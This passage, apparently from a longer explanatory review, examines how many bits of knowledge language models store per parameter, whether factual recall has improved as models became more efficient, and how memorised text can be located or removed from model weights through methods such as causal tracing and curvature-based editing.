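Wording can't explain the whole gap, however. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on random triples of subject, relation and object instead of sentences, and looked for the smallest model that got every triple right. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 things, so each object carried about 14 bits and the whole set about 700,000. The smallest model that learned it had about 321,000 parameters, or 2.18 bits per parameter. Across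 the six largest datasets, the figure ranged from 2.04 to 2.19.

Basareh and colleagues put more weight on the size of the network outside the table that gives each name its own list of numbers. That table held nearly all of those 321,000 parameters. The rest of the network needed only 4,617, and it grew much more slowly than the number of facts. But the table has to grow with the number of names, so the overall figure levelled off at about 2.

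The studies also differ in how completely a model had to learn its data. Basareh and colleagues required every fact to be right, while the ceiling for random strings comes from models given more data than they can hold, which may learn each string only in part. Tan and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, on random strings. It stored 1.91 bits per parameter when it learned 93 per cent of its data, and 2.22 when it had twice as much data and learned only 54 per cent. None of these studies isolates the differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap.

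*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter for small models. Song and Ye trained the models to match short inputs with random labels and counted only the information in the labels, about 6.8 bits per example. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. Both discourage memorisation, so the figure reflects this training method more than the network's capacity.

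| Study | What the models learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, half precision | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, full precision | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
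| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, all correct | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, with dropout and weight decay | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines the two best-known figures for storage capacity into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Whether better training recipes can raise that range is a separate question.

### When patterns take over

Real text, unlike random strings, has patterns as well as details specific to each passage. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using a large model trained on the wider collection as the reference. The models memorised small datasets much as they had memorised random strings. Once a dataset held more information than a model could store, unintended memorisation fell and the model became better at predicting text it had not seen.

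Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model has no room left to store passages separately, it can reduce its loss further only by storing what they have in common. One shared pattern lowers the loss on many passages at once. The passages the models still memorised tended to contain rare words, often from languages other than English, and shared patterns would help least with such passages.

The switch also appears in the loss on unseen text. As the dataset grew, this loss rose to a peak near the point where the data filled the model's capacity, and then fell. This pattern is an example of double descent, in which performance on new data improves, gets worse and then improves again as the model or the dataset grows. The peak may occur because a model with just enough room for its training data can fit that data by using nearly all its capacity to store details, which leaves little for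 general patterns.

Morris and colleagues first called the switch "grokking", but the abstract of the version published in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word. Grokking usually means a delay within a single training run. For example, a small network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums soon gets all of them right, but starts to get unseen sums right only much later. Morris and colleagues instead compared different models trained on datasets of different sizes.

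Song and Ye studied grokking in the usual sense and found that models can generalise without running out of room to memorise. Their models learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p, as hours do at 12. For p = 113 there were 6,328 training examples, whose labels hold about 43,000 bits, enough to fill a model with 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. Some larger models generalised immediately, without memorising the examples first, even though they had room to do so.

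Song and Ye's explanation is a race between two ways of fitting the data. They timed how long a model of each size took to fit random labels with the same information content, and how long it took to get unseen divisions right. Memorising slowed down steeply as the data took up more of a model's capacity:

passes through the data ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

Here f is the fraction of capacity that the data would fill. At a tenth of capacity the formula gives about 37 passes, and at half it gives about 3,100. Small models therefore learned the general method before they memorised the data, so generalisation was not delayed. Larger models memorised faster, and above a certain size they memorised before they generalised. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began about 32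 per cent below the predicted size. This is strong evidence that grokking in modular division depends on the relative speeds of memorising and generalising, but much weaker evidence about web text, which has no single rule to discover.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model that read most of its text only once. The model fitted different groups of documents at different times, and its scores on related tests improved later, with a longer delay for harder material. But Li and colleagues count a document as memorised when its loss becomes low and stays low, which they acknowledge can happen before the model has read it. Their measure therefore mixes memory with the general patterns that Morris and colleagues try to subtract.

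Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied grammar, where a general rule is easier to identify. They gave 60-million-parameter models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which the model rated as more probable. For five grammatical patterns, accuracy reached 80 per cent sooner on pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For a sixth, the other pairs showed no delay. Phrases that appear word for word may also contain more common words, which could explain the result, and the comparison with random groups of the same size doesn't rule this out.

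Limited capacity doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a procedure either. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic and on facts. The smaller models could extend the arithmetic to unseen cases but failed to memorise the facts, and the larger ones did the opposite. When models were trained on both tasks together, none of any size could extend the arithmetic. Web text is also a mixture, so this result counts against the idea that limited capacity alone makes models learn rules from examples, although much larger models do learn arithmetic from the web.

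### The arithmetic for a model with 8 billion parameters

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per training token.

Text needs far more than this, even when well compressed. Chang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.0 on web pages new to the larger Olmo 3, which equals about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 28.8 billion bits would hold 9.6 billion tokens, or one in every 1,560, leaving no room for grammar. The model therefore can't be a copy of the web, even a well-compressed one. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues found that once the data far exceeded the model's capacity, tests for whether a passage had been in the training set did no better than chance on average.

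An average of 0.002 bits doesn't show how much a model stores of any particular passage. A model can store nearly all of a page that appears many times, as Chang and colleagues' models did, and nothing of most others. Chiang's comparison with a blurry JPEG is therefore partly right, since a lossy copy may discard almost everything, but a model's losses are much more uneven than a compressed photograph's. A memorised page in a model's output is good evidence about that page but very little evidence of how the model produces the rest of its text.

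Those who think that models mainly learn procedures can use the same arithmetic to argue that most of the web survives only as general patterns, but not that a model has little room for facts. At 2 bits per parameter, the same model could hold 16 billion bits. A biography takes 47.6 bits, plus about 3 bits for the name if names are chosen as in Allen-Zhu and Li's largest dataset, which drew 20 million from a pool of 160 million. The model could therefore hold biographies of about 316 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They base this on a count of 20.5 billion words, which they believe contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Nobody has measured the 14 billion figure, and facts are much harder to count in real text than in invented biographies.

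The capacity figure assumes ideal training, with 1,000 exposures to every fact and no other text, which partly explains why models with so much room still get many facts wrong. With 100 exposures, the model would hold half as many biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on text in which seven eighths described people who appeared too rarely for a model to learn about them. In that mix, with 100 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity for useful facts could fall by another factor of 20. If both losses applied to the 8-billion-parameter model, it would hold about 8 million biographies instead of 336 million.

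Repetitive filler did not cause this loss of capacity. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose on real pages. Whether a model stores a rare fact therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the number of parameters, and even a stored fact may be hard to retrieve.

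Tan and colleagues found that a model can partly learn a fact. They hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among the examples for a fine-tuning task, and trained an adapter on the whole set three times. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. Storing 4.5 bits is equivalent to narrowing 90 million possibilities to about 4 million, so the model had learned something about the number but was still very unlikely to output it. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the adapter stored nothing about these numbers, because the model never produced one by chance and so never received a reward for one.

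## Whether facts shrink as models become more efficient

A capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter would matter less if each generation of models needed fewer bits to store the same facts. On tests of reasoning, small models now match much larger ones from a year or two earlier. If facts followed the same trend, a model small enough for a phone would soon store the facts that the largest models store today. False answers caused by missing facts would become rarer without any growth in model size.

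### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the trend with a ratio they call capability density. If a model has N parameters, its density is

ρ = N̂ / N

where N̂, the effective size, is the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same test score. A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size.

Finding N̂ takes two fitted curves. The first describes how the loss on test answers falls as a model gains parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

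L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Xiao and colleagues fitted the first curve to six small models of their own, with between 5 million and 830 million parameters. The second curve converts loss into a test score. It is S-shaped because scores level off near random guessing at one end and near their maximum at the other. Most of the small models scored no better than random guessing, so the researchers also used larger published models to fit this curve. To get a model's effective size, they used the second curve to find the loss that matched its test score, then used the first to find the number of parameters that would give that loss, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

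The team measured the density of 29 open base models on five tests, one of general knowledge and the others of logic, mathematics and code. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, performed as well as Mistral-7B, which came out four months earlier and has about three times as many parameters. Tsinghua University, where half of the team works, attributes rising density to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing.

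Part of the rise in density may come from training on more text, because density compares parameter counts without accounting for computation. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, so a small model trained on 15 trillion will look dense even if its training method is no better. The effective sizes of large models also depend on extrapolating a curve well beyond the models used to fit it, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate varies with the tests and reference models. The trend is real on these five tests, but calling it a "law" suggests more certainty than this evidence supports.

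### What a founding year costs

A procedure can take up less space if training finds a shorter way to represent it, but this is mostly not possible for a fact such as a founding year. If an institution could have opened in any of 500 equally likely years, specifying the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that fills about 4.5 parameters, so a million such dates fill about 4.5 million, not counting the names that go with them. The formula for a slope, by contrast, takes the same space however many slopes a model has to calculate.

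A model can store a fact in slightly fewer bits if it has learned a pattern that narrows the possibilities. For example, if it has learned that a country's polytechnics all opened in the past 64 years, it needs only 6 bits to store the year a particular one opened. But once a model has used every such pattern, no architecture or training method can reduce the number of bits that remain.

This argument implies that each fact requires a minimum amount of capacity, but not that models already use their capacity fully. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with useless text showed that a model can waste most of its capacity, so better training could still increase the number of facts that a model of a given size stores.

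### Fourteen hundred questions

Larger models have long been known to do better on rare facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25 per cent of questions right when there were about ten such documents and over 55 per cent when there were ten thousand. Accuracy on the rare questions improved with model size, but so slowly that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them.

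Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, tested whether newer models of the same size do better. His *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, begins with an informal experiment. For three years, Li had asked newly released models about Hackergame, a security contest at the University of Science and Technology of China. GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges, while a later model listed real ones. GPT-4o had apparently learned the form of an answer but not the facts. The example does not show that size made the difference, since the later model may also have trained on more pages about the contest.

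To measure this properly, Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A question in the first tier asks for the capital of Norway. One in the last asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into (the Soyana). Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and questions that all six missed went into the seventh tier. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

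A model's score is its percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line gives 39 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2. It gives 72 per cent for a trillion parameters, and Kimi K2.7, which has about that many, scored 72.4. Size accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in scores. Li then used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models, as part of an evaluation of 201 models.

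Some of this fit is guaranteed by how Li chose the questions. He used larger landmark models to define the harder tiers, and he dropped the roughly 15 per cent of candidate questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong. He also left out some open models that refused unusually often or that post-training had damaged. SimpleQA, whose questions Li did not choose, gives a similar fit, but only ten of the open models had published scores on it.

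The results agree with those of Kandpal and colleagues about frequency, and add that accuracy depends on how often the text states the particular fact. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73 per cent of questions about names right but only 47 per cent of questions about founding years. For the most obscure things, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few mention when it opened. Between 37 and 47 per cent of answers about founding years were false, compared with under 1 per cent for capitals, probably because any four-digit number in the right range looks plausible.

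### The trend over time

To look for a Densing Law of facts, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and added the release date to the regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

If factual density doubled every 3.5 months, the doubling time Li used, a model of fixed size would improve as much every 3.5 months as it would from having twice the parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score would rise by 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or 0.0129, a month, which is about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was +0.0013 a month (95 per cent interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), which is indistinguishable from zero.

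Mistral-7B, the model that MiniCPM quickly matched, scored 37.6 per cent on Li's questions. Qwen3.5-9B, a slightly larger model released more than two years later, scored 44.1 per cent, a gain of 6.5 points. At the Densing Law's rate, the gain would have been over 30 points.

Li also compared published scores on other tests, again holding size fixed:

| Test | Subject | Open models | Percentage points gained per month |
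|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions that need more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Mostly obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The contrast is large and in the direction we would expect if storing a fact such as a founding year takes up model capacity. However, the regression rules out only rapid improvement. In this fit, doubling a model's parameters adds a little over 4 points. Factual density would therefore double in about 13 months at the top of the interval, a gain of 0.33 points a month, and in nearly three years at the central estimate.

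The regression also describes the average model, whereas the Densing Law describes the best one at each date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8 per cent, while the company's older V3, with 671 billion, scored 68.8. According to Li's regression, Flash's score is typical of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. A single exception is weak evidence about the average, but it suggests that at least some models had room for more facts than they learned.

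### How well the result holds up

Soon after Li's analysis appeared, two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence repeated it in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One was which country Cape Simpson is in, with "Greenland" as the expected answer, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. They also found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. At that time Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so raising negative scores to zero helped small models that guessed a lot.

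Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He also said that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. His revised version drops 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

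The flat trend proved much more robust than the size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence refitted it with separate terms for each company and each model family, without the reasoning variants, without the open landmark models, and with and without the floor at zero. In every refit, the trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero. An error of a factor of three makes an estimate for one closed model nearly useless, but it matters far less for a trend across a hundred models whose sizes are known. Benjamin and Lawrence object to Li's claim to have "falsified" the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover factual recall. They read the result as showing that open models of a given size have not become better at recalling rare facts, which is a narrower and better supported claim.

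Refusals are harder to deal with, because Li's score gives them the same zero as wrong answers. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 34 per cent of the fifth-tier questions right and 2 per cent wrong, and refused the rest. With reasoning on, the same weights got 84 per cent right. If newer models refuse more often, the trend could look flat despite a real gain in stored facts. The trend was also flat under the earlier scoring, which penalised wrong answers but not refusals, but that scoring also gave no credit for a stored fact when the model refused to answer. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing either. On one benchmark, frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts tested, including many they failed to recall.

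### Adding parameters without computation, and the reverse

In an ordinary model, more parameters also mean more computation for every token, so it is unclear which one helps with facts. Two architectures separate parameter count from computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. One version of Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters in total but uses only 17 billion for each token. It scored 64.7 per cent on Li's questions, about the score his line gives for a model with 356 billion parameters.

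Across 41 such models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variance in scores, and active parameters, the ones used for each token, explained 41 per cent. This suggests that a model stores facts across all its experts. But the gap exaggerates the difference because, as Benjamin and Lawrence note, most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers the share of variance that active parameters can explain. In the first version of the study, the typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. There are also large exceptions, such as Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion total parameters but scored like a model with 4 to 6 billion.

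The time trend also depends on which parameters are counted. When Li counted only active parameters, scores rose by 0.0084 a month, about two thirds of the rate the Densing Law predicts. He attributes the rise to the growing share of mixture-of-experts models among new releases, because the active count leaves out many of their parameters. If he is right, storing a given number of facts takes as much memory as before but less computation per token.

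Looped models, by contrast, add computation without adding parameters. An ordinary model passes each token's internal representation through its stack of layers once. A looped model passes it through the same stack several times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four passes. After each pass, a small component called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop. The model stops once the accumulated probability crosses a threshold, so easy tokens can take fewer passes. Ordinary training tends to make the gate use every pass, so the researchers added a loss term that encourages a spread of probability across the passes.

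After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the two Ouro models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The ordinary models had different training data, so that comparison can't show where the gain came from. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li. Looped and non-looped models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at tasks that require combining facts, such as working out where a person's employer is based after learning the employer's name and location separately.

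This is better evidence than Li's regression that storage and reasoning depend on different resources, because it deliberately varies the number of passes instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. Another pass gives a model another chance to use a fact but adds no parameters to store one. Li's comparison of 30 models with and without a reasoning mode is consistent with this. Writing out reasoning raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points and did not help in the most obscure tier.

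### Why the saved space has not gone to facts

Li assumes that a model's parameters are divided among facts, procedures and language, and explains the flat trend by saying that newer models need fewer parameters only for procedures and language. But if those two now take less space in a model of the same size, the saved space could hold more facts, and factual scores should rise. Perhaps procedures never took much space, or newer models use the saved space for more procedures.

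Training data may be the better explanation. As a commenter on the reanalysis pointed out, developers have little commercial reason to teach a model the founding years of small museums. They can gain more from synthetic data and practice at solving problems. Olmo 3.1 is consistent with this, since its mathematics score rose as its PopQA score fell. It has 32 billion parameters but scored 41.5 per cent on Li's questions, which his line predicts for a model with about 12 billion. If data is the reason, the flat trend partly reflects what developers choose to teach, and a company that wanted a small model to know more rare facts could probably improve on that trend until the model reached its capacity.

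## Removing memorised text from a model's weights

If a model stores facts and procedures in different parameters, researchers should be able to delete the facts and keep the procedures. The remaining model would be close to the "cognitive core" that Karpathy wants. The first attempts targeted one fact at a time and began by searching for where the network stores it.

### The search for where facts are stored

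A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes text in a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward network. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared the feed-forward network to a lookup table. If x is the list of numbers that represents the current position, the network computes

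output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The rows of the matrix K are keys, and the rows of V are values. The network compares x with every key, the function f turns each match into a strength, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those strengths. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value raises the probability of the tokens that usually come next. For example, one key might detect mentions of the Space Needle, and its value might make "Seattle" more likely. Each key and its value make up a neuron.

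In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find which layers matter for a given fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, but adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original values at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability comes back. Meng and colleagues found that the effects were largest, on average, in the earlier layers. They therefore built an editing method, ROME, which writes a new key and value into one feed-forward network in that region so that the model gives a different answer.

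ROME works well, but apparently not because it edits the layers where tracing locates a fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and tried editing them at several layers. If an edit has to reach where the model stores a fact, it should work best at the layers that tracing picks out for that fact. At ROME's default layer, 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. There wasn't much variance to explain, because edits at every tested layer except the last achieved, on average, over 96 per cent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. But the result also held for other editing methods,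 models and datasets.

Researchers now have good reason to doubt that a fact has a single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for small sets of layers, or routes, that are enough to recall a fact. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the other layers information about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". The routes averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and some skipped layers. For about four in five facts, they also found a second route through deeper layers, though it is unclear whether the models normally use it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step that recall depends on, wherever the fact is stored, which would explain why tracing didn't predict the best layer.

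Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Averages over many facts vary less. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early-to-middle region in four models.

Some evidence still suggests that facts have precise locations in a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that suppressing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B could stop the model recalling facts about one particular person or thing, although the evidence from six other models was weaker. Such a neuron may only give access to facts that the model stores elsewhere. *Darkness Visible* (2026) makes a similar argument about the "knowledge neurons" identified by an earlier method. That method picked out many of the same neurons for unrelated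 facts about Paris, Jupiter and gold, and switching off the top 20 made the right answers 8 percentage points more likely on average.

Editing a fact doesn't necessarily erase the old answer either. According to *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), adding a suitable prefix to the prompt can bring back an answer that an edit had suppressed.

### Why memorised text looks flat

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for something that memorised passages have in common instead of trying to locate each memory. Such passages can be very long. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, notes that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a four-word prompt.

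Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. Training leaves the parameters near a low point of the loss, so moving away from it tends to make predictions worse. If someone shifts the parameters by a distance s in some direction, the loss rises by roughly

½ h s²

where h is the curvature in that direction. When h is large, even a small shift does a lot of damage. When h is near zero, the direction is flat and a small shift hardly matters. The Hessian, which influence functions also need, records these curvatures.

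For a single memorised passage, the loss is sharply curved in some directions, because reciting the exact words depends on precise parameter values. General patterns tolerate small changes better. Averaged over many passages, however, the loss is more sharply curved in the directions used for general patterns. Suppose one direction matters only for reciting one of 1,000 passages. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.1. Another direction, which the model uses for grammar in every passage, has a curvature of 5 each time, so its average is 5. Directions that are flat on average should therefore include those that the model uses to recite particular passages.

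Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorised text uses the flat directions more than other text does. They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose training text is also public. In the feed-forward network of layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to the other text. Both kinds of text therefore use both sets of directions, but to different degrees.

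### How the edit works

The edit deletes the flat directions from a few weight matrices. It estimates curvature with K-FAC, a simpler form of the approximation that Ruis and colleagues used for influence functions. For each weight matrix W, K-FAC likewise uses two smaller matrices, one for the incoming signals and one for the error signals. Each of these smaller matrices has perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures its strength.

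Write uᵢ and λᵢ for the directions and strengths of the error signals, and vⱼ and μⱼ for those of the incoming signals. Each pair of directions gives one component of the weight matrix, and the matrix is a weighted sum of them all:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The component for i and j has an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and sets every other Cᵢⱼ to zero. Suppose the strengths are 3 and 1 for the error signals and 4 and 1 for the incoming signals. The four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first accounts for 60 per cent by itself, so the edit deletes the other three.

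Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of text and edited three of the model's 32 layers, all late in the model. The method doesn't need a list of passages to forget, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete.

### What the edited model could still do

The researchers collected passages that the model could recite. Given 64 tokens from the training text, it produced the next 48 exactly in 99.9 per cent of cases before the edit and 3.4 per cent afterwards. For historical quotations, where it only had to supply the last eight tokens, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities held up much better:

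| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages | 3–16% |

The trivia test TriviaQA can be given open-book, with a text that contains the answer, or closed-book, where the model must rely on what its parameters hold. This makes the comparison fairly direct. After editing, the closed-book score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent, but the score with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt fell only from 76.0 to 72.0. The edited model could still find answers in a text but recalled fewer from its parameters.

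The improvements in logical reasoning were small. The largest was on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with words such as "not" and "and". The score rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, or 12 more correct answers out of 250.

Some kinds of fact survived much better than others. Accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell 78 per cent from its earlier level. The averaging argument predicts this. If a fact appears on thousands of pages, the directions that hold it affect the loss on all of them, so the loss should curve more along those directions than along the directions for a rare fact. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an older Olmo model with different training data.

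The edited model lost the memorised words of a poem but could still imitate its style. Given the start of Emily Dickinson's line "'Heaven'—is what I cannot", the original model continued with "reach!" and the next line of the poem. The edited model wrote "go! The Earth—is what I know!", with Dickinson's dashes and exclamation marks. The edited version of a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, placed the Dursleys of Privet Drive in "the village of Barnsley". These are only a few examples, but they fit the idea that models hallucinate when a general pattern fills in for a missing detail.

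The edit doesn't produce Karpathy's cognitive core. The edited model still had most of its facts, since it kept at least about three quarters of its closed-book scores, and it lost up to a third of its mathematics performance.

### How clean the separation is

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the average probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about a sixth. The edit didn't remove everything the model had memorised, either. When the researchers shifted the prompts slightly, the average length of the model's exact recitations doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they note that further training tends to bring memorised text back.

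Suppressing recitation may not require curvature. A simpler edit, which ranks the components of a weight matrix by size and needs no data, reduced recitation to 3.0 per cent of the training passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations. It also increased perplexity slightly less than the curvature-based edit did.

The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in an image classifier, where the researchers could control what the model had to memorise. They gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels, and the model learned to give the wrong label for 81.6 per cent of these. After the curvature edit, it gave the wrong label for only 3.5 per cent and the true label for 66.5 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent after the simpler edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned the general patterns that identify these images, but its memory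 of the wrong labels had overridden them.

The language results come from a single family of models, and the edit was less effective in the smaller model, which still reproduced 27.7 per cent of the quotations. In a follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in other kinds of network, which were small enough to calculate curvature exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard set of photographs. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30 per cent on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, so no cut-off separated the two.

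When Bernstein and colleagues mislabelled some of the photographs, they could separate memorised labels from general patterns more cleanly if they left those photographs out of the curvature calculation. Leaving out memorised passages would be difficult with web text, because researchers don't know in advance which ones a model has memorised.

In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers on a limited set of regression problems. The transformers got better at new problems at first, then worse as they memorised the training problems. Deleting flat directions from a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new problems, while doing the same to an attention layer reduced performance further. But attention may still matter for reciting text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads, the units that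 make up an attention layer, also reduced recitation in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models.

### Whether arithmetic is memory or procedure

Apart from recitation, mathematics declined most. The score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out 80 and 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its answers did not always match the original's so closely, but other tests suggest that the damage was specific to numbers. Accuracy at counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. In one set of exam questions, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26.

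These results don't fit easily with a simple division between facts and procedures. Addition is a procedure, and the documents that influence simple arithmetic suggest that models don't mainly recall sums. Yet the edit meant to remove memorised text also damaged arithmetic.

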